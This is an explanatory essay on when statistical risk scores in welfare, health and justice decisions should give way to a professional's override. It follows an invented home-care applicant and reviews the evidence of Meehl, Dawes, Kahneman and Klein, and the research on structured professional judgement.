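# Where model scores should give way to professional judgement in automated decisions

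## What a model measures and where judgement enters

Many courts, hospitals, welfare agencies, insurers and employers now consult a model before making decisions about people. The model takes recorded facts about a person and returns a score, which is a number or a class that usually estimates how likely some outcome is. Some models are points tables that fit on a sheet of paper, and others are machine learning systems fitted to many thousands of past cases. With either kind, the organisation has to decide how much authority the score carries and when a trained person may set it aside. An authorised person overrides the model when they depart from its recommendation in a particular case. Whether an override makes sense depends on which part of the process has gone wrong, and that part may be a measurement or a choice somebody made.

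### One application for home care

Mrs Lane, an invented applicant, is 82, lives alone and has asked her local agency for help at home. An assessor visits and records on a form that she has lost 5% of her weight in the past month, uses oxygen and went to the emergency room once in the spring. Real forms collect similar information. A job aid for home care assessors from the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) lists weight loss, oxygen therapy and emergency visits among the inputs to a six-point scale, on which a higher score means a greater likelihood of unplanned emergency visits.

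The agency wants to know whether Mrs Lane will come to harm without help. Nobody records that, so the agency's designers chose a proxy, a stand-in they could count, which was an unplanned emergency visit within six months. The model compares Mrs Lane's answers with those of past applicants and returns 0.25, a one in four chance of such a visit. The agency provides care to anyone who scores above its threshold of 0.20, so she gets care.

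The score is a measurement in the sense that later events can prove it wrong, while the proxy and the threshold are choices. Data can inform those choices, but the agency could not have learned from any amount of data how bad it is to leave a frail woman without help. Even the recorded facts depend partly on choices. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a finding by Human Rights Watch about Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which counted a claimant's income over a rolling month that began with the claim. Someone who received a £1,000 monthly salary on 30 March and another on 29 April could lose benefit because the rule for adding up these real payments made them appear to earn £2,000 a month.

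### Validity, reliability and calibration

A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) illustrate validity with models that courts use to predict reoffending. Developers often train these models on rearrests because nobody can observe all crime. Such a model may predict arrests well but reoffending poorly, since arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates.

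One way to check a proxy is to compare the score with an outcome the model was not built to predict. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child welfare model that predicts removal from home, found that children with higher scores were also at higher risk of a later hospital visit for injury. That is decent evidence for the proxy, and much stronger than agreement with a similar tool would be. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two risk models that both rely on arrests will probably agree with each other, whether or not arrests are a good record of crime.

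Reliability is a separate question of whether a second assessment would give the same score. Jacobs and Wallach cite an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, received 6 out of 100 from a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. In home care, the arithmetic is usually stable but the recorded answers vary. A second assessor who met Mrs Lane on a good morning might record fewer difficulties and get a score of 0.18, which is below the threshold.

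The agency could reduce random error of this kind by averaging several assessments, but averaging would not correct for a bad proxy, which pushes scores in the same direction every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable? (2025)* makes the same distinction, treating systematic error as a problem of validity and random error as one of reliability. Validity requires some reliability, but even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing.

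If a model is calibrated, about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.30 turn out to have the outcome. Calibration describes groups of cases. Of a hundred applicants with Mrs Lane's score, about 25 will make an emergency visit, but the score does not show which 25.

Calibration is a limited test of a model. A model that gave every applicant the average rate would be calibrated but useless for telling one applicant from another. Calibration also tests the model only against the proxy it predicts, so a model could be exactly right about emergency visits and still be quite wrong about need.

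### Where the threshold comes from

To base a decision on a predicted probability, people need a threshold for acting on it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man whose predicted risk of prostate cancer is 40%. Nobody can use that prediction to decide on a biopsy without knowing whether 40% is high or low. The usual way to set the threshold is to compare how harmful the two possible errors would be.

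Let p be the probability that Mrs Lane needs the care. If the agency provides it, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has acted needlessly, at a cost of C1. If the agency refuses, there is a probability of p that it has failed to act when it should have, at a cost of C2. Providing care has the lower expected cost when

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (C1 + C2) > C1, and therefore

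p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) gives the same rule for medical treatment, with the benefit of treating a sick patient in place of C2.

Suppose the agency judges a missed case four times as bad as a needless care package. Then C1 is 1, C2 is 4 and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. At Mrs Lane's score of 0.25, the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 for refusal and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for care, so she gets care. Now suppose a new director thinks the two errors equally bad. The threshold rises to 1/2, or 0.50. The expected loss is now 0.25 for refusal and still 0.75 for care, so the agency refuses her. Her health, her score and the model's accuracy are unchanged. The decision changed because the new director weighs the two errors differently.

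We can also work backwards from a cut-off to the relative harms it implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not below it, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. An organisation that picks a cut-off without discussing these harms has still taken a position on how they compare.

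People who judge models by accuracy often treat both kinds of error as equally serious without noticing. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking models by the share of cases they get right is equivalent to giving the two errors equal weight. In criminal sentencing, wrongful imprisonment would then count the same as wrongful release. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

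The formula requires calibrated scores, at least around the threshold. If only 15 in every 100 applicants with a score of 0.25 have the outcome, Mrs Lane belongs below the 0.20 threshold despite her score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities (2025)* explains that with one fixed threshold, calibration at that point is enough, as long as the model puts other cases on the correct side of it. An organisation that expects to move its threshold needs scores that are calibrated wherever the threshold might go.

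C2 also has to mean the loss that care would have prevented. If home care does little to keep people out of hospital, C2 is small and the threshold should rise.

The formula treats each applicant separately, but an agency with money for 200 packages may simply take the 200 highest scores. Mrs Lane's result would then depend on who else applied that month. Flores and colleagues treat such quotas as a separate kind of decision, with intensive care beds as their example.

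Rousson and Zumbrunn describe the ratio as typically subjective and expect it to vary between clinicians and between patients. Mrs Lane lives alone, and if she falls she may lie on the floor until morning. Missing her case could well be worse than missing that of a neighbour whose husband is at home. A single threshold for everybody does not account for this difference. Accounting for it requires either a more detailed rule or discretion, meaning authority to choose among outcomes using reasons the rule does not list.

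### Four limits, and what a person could add

An override can improve on a score only if the person brings something the score lacks. What that might be depends on why the model falls short.

*The model predicts the wrong thing.* Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. Many of these predict future costs as a proxy for future needs. But costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it identified for enrolment were Black.

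The agency's own past decisions can create a less obvious version of this problem. If care kept earlier applicants like Mrs Lane out of hospital, a model fitted to their records will rate people like her as low risk. Coston and colleagues describe this problem in child welfare, where such a model would screen out the families an investigation is likely to help. A caseworker may spot a mismatch in a single file, such as an applicant who never goes to the emergency room because the nearest one is two hours away. But because a bad proxy affects every file, changing what the model predicts is usually a better repair than correcting files one at a time.

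*The case is unlike the model's data.* *The Method for Assigning Priority Levels (MAPLe)* (2008) introduced a Canadian tool that sorts home care clients into five priority levels. Its developers looked for facts that predicted nursing home placement and caregiver distress, among other outcomes, and compared results across several places. In the Ontario data used to build the tool, 33.1% of clients at the "very high" level were rated better off living elsewhere, compared with 84.2% in Nova Scotia and 7.3% in the American state of Georgia.

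The comparison does not explain the gap, which could come from different services or rating habits as much as from different clients. Everywhere except Japan, the top level had a higher share than the bottom one, so the ranking was fairly consistent across places. The probability for a given level was not, which is a warning because the threshold formula needs a probability. A person can recognise that an applicant has a rare disease, or comes from a population the data do not cover, and can give the score less weight. It is less certain that she will then decide better, since she may never have met such a case either.

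*The model lacks a decisive fact.* Mrs Lane's daughter lives next door and cooks for her every evening, but is moving abroad next month. The form has no box for this, and the assessor knows about it only because Mrs Lane mentioned it at the door. Relevant facts that are available to the decision-maker but not to the model are called private information, and they are probably the most straightforward reason for an override. But the assessor also sees a tidy kitchen and a cheerful manner, and may mistake them for evidence.

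*The decision depends on values.* Mrs Lane might prefer some danger at home to frequent visits from strangers. Or the agency might have to choose between helping her and giving the same hours of help to a younger man who could then return to work. A better prediction would not settle either question. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority CNIL, considers automated systems inadequate where a decision depends on ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as on likelihoods.

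Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes about values should be held openly, because the people a system affects find it harder to take part when the disputed choices are built into the mathematics. A person can hear Mrs Lane's reasons and give some in return. But two conscientious assessors may weigh safety against independence differently, so an agency might reasonably prefer to settle the matter once, in a published rule. Coston and colleagues separate values from validity and put validity first because, they argue, it is hard to judge whether a model serves anyone's values before knowing what it measures.

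### How much the system decides

How far the assessor can act on any of this depends on the authority her agency has given the model. Some systems are advisory, and a person considers the score along with everything else before making the decision. CIHI presents MAPLe this way, as a decision-support tool for setting priorities and planning resources.

In other systems, the model's result stands unless somebody overrides it. Australia's disability insurance scheme came close to this in 2023, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. Algorithms generated a typical support package from a person's age, disability and level of function. A delegate of the agency had to sign the plan and staff could modify it, so in form a person still decided, but in practice everyone started from the generated draft.

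Some systems cannot be overridden at all by the person handling the case. One is an Australian aged care tool that a parliamentary committee wanted clinicians to be able to overrule, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). An appeal may still be possible, but it comes after the decision, and Mrs Lane would have to know that she could bring one.

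A system's official description can be misleading about who makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied banks with scores, and a bank employee formally made each lending decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless treated the score as an automated decision. According to Barot, it did so because employees systematically followed the score. In her view, oversight is real only if the person can detect errors and depart from the output.

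People who accept all of these distinctions can still disagree about what an agency should do in Mrs Lane's case. They may disagree about whether overrides improve decisions. An assessor may do better than the model because she knows about the daughter, or worse because the tidy kitchen impresses her, so evidence is needed to show whether overrides help overall. They may also disagree about how organisations decide in practice which cases are exceptions, meaning cases that the general rule should not govern, and whether the rule's designers or the person handling the case should identify them. A third disagreement is about accountability. If the agency relies on a score for a purpose the model cannot support, and nobody admits it, people may dispute who has to explain the refusal to Mrs Lane and to whom that person answers for it.

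## The case for letting the model decide almost every time

The oldest argument for trusting Mrs Lane's score over her assessor comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl described two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In what he called the clinical method, a professional thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues in a case conference. The other method, which his successors call mechanical, applies a fixed rule, such as an equation or a points table, that gives the same answer whoever uses it. They hold that when the two methods disagree, the organisation should nearly always follow the rule.

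An agency cannot follow both a model and a professional when their predictions call for opposite decisions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, use the example of a dental school applicant to answer the many people who say a sensible agency would use both. If an equation predicts that he will do well and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit him and reject him. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, lists his demonstration that this conflict is real among his main contributions.

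Professionals would still have plenty to do, because somebody has to collect the facts, and many of the facts are themselves judgements. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. On this view, Mrs Lane's assessor should still visit her, look carefully and record what she finds, but the agency should use the rule to combine those findings.

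### Why a fixed rule combines evidence better

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom eventually died. Expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded its features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features did predict survival when the researcher combined them in an equation.

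Models outperform experts partly because experts are inconsistent. Researchers can fit an equation to an expert's past predictions and then use it in the expert's place, a technique psychologists call bootstrapping. In one study, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings. All 80 were less accurate than the equations fitted to their own predictions. The average correlation with actual grades was 0.33 for the graduate students and 0.50 for their equations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

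Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers were right 74% of the time, against 72% for equations fitted to their judgements. A second researcher then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and found that 72% of the equations beat the officers they were fitted to. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was 80% accurate.

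A fixed rule gives identical cases the same answer, which professionals often fail to do. Kahneman and colleagues, writing in Harvard Business Review (2016), describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. Kahneman calls such variation noise. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports that two of the three compared the prices that different underwriters at an insurance company set for identical policies. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two quotes, so if that average were $10,000, one underwriter would charge $7,250 and the other $12,750. Among claims adjusters valuing identical claims, the median difference was 43%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein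 asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

Some of this variation comes from steady differences between people, since one underwriter may charge more than another across the board. Some comes from how a particular person reacts to a particular case, and some from the same person judging the same case differently on another day. A rule removes all three once the inputs are on the form. An assessor who refused someone last month and then heard that he had been found on the floor may take weight loss more seriously for a while, whereas the points a rule gives for weight loss stay the same until somebody revises the table. Details the form doesn't record, such as Mrs Lane's tidy kitchen, also cannot affect the score.

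The insurance audit measured disagreement, which is only part of error. A rule can be perfectly consistent and still rest on a bad proxy, so consistency is a good reason to prefer a rule only if the rule is also reasonably accurate. Meehl's followers set out to show that rules are accurate enough by counting studies.

### The count of 136 studies

When Meehl published his book, there were about 20 comparisons of human judgement with statistical prediction. Once a misreading of one is corrected, the statistical method did at least as well in all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest later count. It covers 136 studies, published in English since the 1920s, that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgement and one mechanical prediction for the same people. These studies contain 617 comparisons,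 on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms.

For each study, Grove and colleagues converted the results to a common scale and took the median difference between mechanical prediction and professional judgement. They counted a win only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. The mechanical method won in 64 studies (47%), the professionals won in 8 (6%), and the two were about equal in the other 64 (47%). On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. Its share of substantial wins ranged from 33% to 47%, depending on how they ran the analysis. Meehl, who favoured mechanical prediction, put the professionals' share slightly lower, at no more than 5%, in a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

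The eight exceptions did not cluster in one field or profession, and neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how well professionals did against the rule. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight to chance and to the extra information the professionals often had. Other researchers have since argued about when expertise becomes reliable, but experts did not regularly win in any field in this count.

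Nearly half of the studies were ties, though, and how to count them depends on something other than accuracy. Grove and Meehl count ties for the rule because rules are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding by case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they also mention a case where the clinician was cheaper. A commercial service charged about $30 to interpret a personality test, which a clinician paid $30 an hour could usually do in 10 to 40 minutes. People who value a hearing in person, or an explanation from someone who has met them, may also reasonably count ties for the professional.

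Later supporters have stated the conclusion more strongly but added little evidence of their own. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout propose a "Golden Rule" for social prediction, that statistical rules are at least as reliable as experts given the same evidence, and typically more so. One of their examples is a formula that predicted auction prices for mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters did. But for the definitive case they refer readers to the same 136 studies.

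### Did the experts have their usual information?

In most of the 136 studies, the professional had all the information the rule had and more. The researchers excluded any study in which the rule had information that the professional lacked. This largely answers the objection a professional might raise, that the comparisons were unfair because a clinician at work can talk to the patient and read the notes, while an experimenter may give him only test scores.

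That majority includes a well-known 1943 study in which the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and a school record. The counsellors had both, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. Extra information can help a professional only if she gives it roughly the right weight, and much of what she learns in an interview should be given no weight at all.

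The objection fails in its usual form, but a narrower version holds. The researchers also excluded some studies in which professionals could decline to predict the hardest cases. This was reasonable, because skipping hard cases makes a method look better than it is. But as a result, the count mostly compares professionals with rules when both judge everybody. An agency deciding about overrides wants to compare the rule alone with the rule when a professional occasionally steps in.

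### Rough weights are often good enough

Dawes went further than Meehl and argued that even a crudely weighted formula tends to beat an expert. He and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 formulas for each of several earlier studies, using the studies' data and choosing the weights at random, except that every fact had to count in the sensible direction. They also tried converting all the measures to a common scale and giving every fact the same weight. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome. The last column is for weights fitted statistically to some cases and tested on others.

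| Prediction | Judges | Equations fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

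Random weights did about as well as the equations fitted to the judges, which suggests that the judges' particular weights mattered little. The 0.19 in the bottom row is uncertain because it comes from only 23 students.

Rough weights work because different weightings of the same facts tend to give similar rankings. Take two uncorrelated measures, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. One formula, X + 2Y, gives Y twice the weight of X, and another, 2X + Y, does the reverse. The covariance of the two formulas is (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.80. If X and Y are positively correlated, the correlation between the formulas is even higher.

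Fitted weights need a lot of data to predict better than equal weights. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula. The study of neurosis and psychosis had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score, and fitted weights predicted much better. The grades studies had 90 students and ten measures, or nine students per measure, and equal weights predicted better. Across the 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that weighted equations did better than unweighted sums, so an agency with good records should use fitted weights.

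An agency can also add up points when it has no recorded outcome to fit a model to, so it would not need to choose a proxy such as emergency visits. It would still have to choose which facts to score, and that choice depends on what it thinks matters. Dawes describes how the Denver police used this method to settle a dispute over ammunition. Policymakers named the qualities they cared about, including stopping power and the risk of serious injury, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally and found a bullet that did better than the standard one on all of them.

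However, a sum of points ranks people without giving the probability that each will come to harm. A ranking is enough for an agency with 200 care packages to hand out, but an agency with a probability threshold of 0.20 would first have to find out how often people with each total come to harm.

### From simple formulas to machine learning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple formulas. The mechanical methods in the 136 studies ranged from a cut-off on a single measure to early artificial intelligence, and Grove and Meehl report that weighted linear equations gave the best results. Formulas that allowed one fact to change the effect of another, as machine learning models routinely do, did somewhat better than the others. But most of that advantage came from one large study, and without it the difference was about two percentage points. Writers in this tradition still use simple examples.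 Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's finding that one can predict whether couples are happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex.

Some of the argument carries over to machine learning. A fixed model of any size gives the same answer to the same inputs, and its weights change only when somebody retrains it. The claim about irrelevant details carries over less well, because a model with hundreds of inputs can pick up accidental patterns that a six-item table can't. Its developers also can't assume that it will work as well in a new setting. Grove and Meehl tell clinicians not to worry much about borrowing a formula from another clinic, partly because rough weights do nearly as well as ideal ones. Their advice suits a short list of facts when everybody knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. It applies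 much less to a complicated model of scans or free text. Field studies of overrides provide more direct evidence on machine learning, but they have their own difficulties.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule the formula. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so sticking to 0.84 would be absurd.

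Grove and Meehl explain why this override is safe. Anyone can check that the man is in a cast, and everyone agrees on how a hip cast restricts movement. Neither is usually true when a parole board decides that a prisoner has had a change of heart. The board may be wrong about the change, and even a real change may be a weak predictor of whether he will offend again.

Grove and Meehl also argue from arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an assessor disagrees with it in 20 cases. Exactly one of them is right in each of those 20. If the assessor is right in 12, she gets 70 − 8 + 12 = 74 predictions right overall and beats the model, but if she is right in only 8, she gets 66. Since the studies show that professionals do not beat formulas overall, Grove and Meehl conclude that professionals tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula.

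This conclusion is too strong for the 64 ties, where the departures must have been right about as often as they were wrong. It also depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose the model would refuse care to all 20 applicants and the assessor would grant it, and she is right about 8. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless package, her overrides prevent 32 units of harm and cause 12, although most of them are wrong. Dawes answered a similar objection by saying that most such decisions pick the best from a group, so what matters is the ranking, and that his critics had not given any weighting of the errors that would make the clinicians do better. His reply applies better when there is a fixed number of places to fill than when each applicant is judged against a threshold.

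Grove and Meehl themselves point out that many disagreements involve no special facts and arise only because the professional weighs the ordinary ones unevenly. Suppose 4 of the assessor's 20 disagreements rested on something like a broken leg and she was right in 3 of them, but she was right in only 5 of the other 16. Her total would still be 66. If she had departed from the model only in those 4 cases, she would have scored 72, more than the model. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that professionals might do best by overriding rarely and only on clear evidence. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

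Meehl's followers worry that people find it hard to keep to such a limit, because almost any case has something unusual about it. People also remember the exceptions they got right. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that a table will tip badly, serves it carelessly and gets the small tip he expected. An assessor who wins care for a woman against the score, and then sees her stay well, may likewise credit their own judgement even if the woman would have been fine without it. Dawes recommends that professionals write down their predictions in advance and count the misses along with the hits.

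Mrs Lane's tidy kitchen fails both of Meehl's conditions. Her daughter's move abroad meets the first, since the assessor can telephone the daughter to check, but not the second, because losing a cooked meal every evening is less certain to lead to an emergency than a hip cast is to keep a man at home. The agency could add a box to the form for carers who are about to leave, and use later records to work out how many points it should be worth, but it could not add a box for every such fact. Grove and Meehl concede that there may be a great many of them, each too rare to include in a formula, and that together they could affect a sizeable group of people.

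## The case for leaving the last word to a trained professional

Defenders of professional authority start from the facts that Grove and Meehl thought too rare to put in a formula. The form has the same questions for everybody, but a trained assessor can notice such facts and ask about them. One applicant may have started hiding his falls from his wife, and another may forget to turn off her stove. An assessor who hears that Mrs Lane's daughter is moving abroad can ask who will cook next month and whether a neighbour has a key.

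The assessor also understands what the service is for, so she can notice when the proxy doesn't reflect a person's need. If Mrs Lane has avoided the hospital since the spring because her last visit frightened her, her score may fall while her need grows.

Finally, the assessor has a duty to Mrs Lane. The people who built the model have not undertaken to look after her, even if its scores are right on average for people like her. The law sometimes enforces such duties. *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk* (Guy, 2008), a dissertation on predicting violence, describes how American courts in the 1970s began to hold clinicians liable for negligently failing to protect a patient's potential victims. Guy also quotes two psychologists, Kropp and Hart, who conclude that Canada's Supreme Court has consistently treated discretion by police, parole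 boards and clinicians as necessary in cases about violence. Kropp and Hart design assessment tools that rely on discretion, so they have a stake in that reading.

A duty gives the professional a reason to try hard, but it doesn't make her judgement accurate.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers on expert intuition, Kahneman showing that it goes wrong and Klein studying experts whose intuition works. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree about a good deal, but their 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reports that they mostly agreed.

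Klein and his colleagues expected commanders of firefighting crews to compare two possible plans, but most thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem and dropped it only if they could not fix the problem. Other researchers studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but when interviewed about particular babies, they described a set of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

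Kahneman's early experience was different. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt he understood each candidate.

Kahneman and Klein explain both experiences by treating intuition as recognition. A nurse recognises a sick baby much as anyone recognises that a friend is tired. This can work only under two conditions. First, the environment must contain signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had enough chance to learn those signs, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

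The cues don't have to make the outcome certain. Poker meets the first condition because good players can learn which bets are favourable, even though they lose some of them. But people can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the ones he had picked out.

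Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone meets the two conditions. People often feel confident because the evidence is consistent, but weak evidence can also be very consistent. An organisation deciding how far to trust its staff should therefore look at the task and the feedback they get, and pay little attention to how sure they sound.

### A firefighter, a radiologist and a parole officer

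A fire commander meets both conditions for ordinary fires. A building usually gives signs before it collapses, and the commander finds out within minutes whether he read them correctly. Over many years he sees a great many fires and talks through others with colleagues. But his skill is limited in situations that nobody has had the chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

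Kahneman and Klein set out conditions that seem to fit part of a radiologist's job, though they do not discuss radiologists. Tumours and fractures look different from healthy tissue in fairly regular ways, but feedback is less consistent. When a radiologist sends a patient for a biopsy, she can learn the result within days if somebody tells her. If she calls a scan normal and misses a cancer, another hospital may find it years later. So she could become very good at judging the suspicious shapes she follows up while learning little about the ones she overlooks.

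A parole officer who predicts whether someone will reoffend within three years has a much harder task. The outcome depends on jobs, friends and policing that nobody can foresee, and it can take years to find out whether he was right. If he has a man returned to prison, he never learns whether the man would have stayed out of trouble. But he may be good at noticing that someone he sees every week has started drinking again, since he can often confirm that within days.

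Professionals are often expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal in most professions. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by whether experience had produced skill. Test pilots, livestock judges and photo interpreters did well, while court judges, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they were expert at only some of their tasks.

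This changes how much the 136 comparisons in the previous section can prove. Most involved noisy or very complex situations, where a formula has the advantage because it picks up weak cues and uses them consistently. Kahneman and Klein say the studies did not show clinicians missing strong cues that a formula had used. Formulas also do better on tasks so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention, such as running airport trains. The evidence against professional judgement is therefore much stronger for parole forecasts than for fire commanders' decisions.

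The regular cues and clear outcomes that help professionals develop skill also help anyone who wants to build a model. Kahneman and Klein say a good algorithm needs an adequate list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, conditions that are unlikely to change and enough benefit to justify the cost. Radiology can meet most of these requirements because hospitals hold large archives of scans. Nobody has comparable records of what fire commanders saw inside burning buildings. Professionals probably have the strongest claim to special skill in work like the commanders', where people can learn the cues but no organisation has recorded them.

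### Structured professional judgement

Forensic psychologists have developed a method for predicting violence that leaves the final decision to the clinician, even though clinical psychologists and psychiatrists are both on Shanteau's list of poor performers. The method is called structured professional judgement, and its best-known tool is the HCR-20, a list of 20 risk factors first published in 1995.

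Mr Hale is an invented patient whose psychiatric hospital is considering discharging him. An assessor interviews him, reads his records and rates each factor as 0 for absent, 1 for possibly present or 2 for present. Ten factors concern his past, such as earlier violence and drug problems. Five concern his present state, including symptoms of serious mental illness, and five concern the future, such as whether his plans are realistic and whether he will keep up his treatment. The list makes the assessor consider his drinking even if he was charming in the interview.

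She then decides which factors matter in his case. According to Gunenc (2025), the third version of the tool, published in 2013, made this a formal step and added three more. The assessor writes a formulation, an explanation of why he has been violent and what might make him violent again. She describes the situations in which that could happen and plans how to prevent them. She rates his overall risk, usually as low, moderate or high, only after completing these steps.

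The assessor never has to add up the ratings. Mr Hale might score 2 on only four factors, for a total of 8 out of a possible 40. If one of them is a plan to move in next door to the former wife he once attacked, the assessor may rate him as high risk. Another man might score 20 for old problems that no longer affect his life and get a moderate rating. Guy describes this freedom as central to the method, because a single factor can matter far more for one person than for another.

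Critics object that structured professional judgement sets out clear steps but leaves the assessor to combine her findings informally. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* acknowledges the complaint about informality, though it favours extending the method to other legal questions. The tool's manual, quoted in Chevalier (2017), *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores*, tells assessors that "we need to tell a story about an individual". Kahneman and Klein give a reason to worry about that advice, since a coherent story can inspire confidence whether or not it is true.

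### How accurate the final judgement is

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. Leaving ties aside, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later became violent had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Guy combined 113 research reports, many of them unpublished. For antisocial behaviour of any kind, the average AUC was 0.68 for structured professional judgement, 0.67 for statistical tools and 0.58 for unstructured judgement. The last figure comes from only six samples, and the three averages describe different groups of people. The table gives fairer comparisons, in which researchers applied both methods to the same people. In Chevalier's comparisons, the two methods are taking the assessor's final rating from a structured tool and ignoring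 that rating and adding up the items instead.

| Source | Samples | Assessor's final rating | Sum of the items | Separate statistical tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guy | 10 | 0.65 | not compared | 0.63 |
| Guy | 44 | not compared | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Chevalier | 69 | 0.701 | 0.698 | not compared |

All three rows are close to ties. Guy's ten samples contained about 1,000 people, too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. Chevalier's 69 samples contained 10,871 people, and the final rating and the sum differed significantly in only eight samples.

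Chevalier also tested whether the final rating added information to the total score. Among people with the same total, a higher final rating was associated with about twice the odds of the predicted outcome. This is the best evidence here that assessors add information of their own. It is less secure than the main comparison because many studies had not reported this analysis, and Chevalier had to ask their authors for more data.

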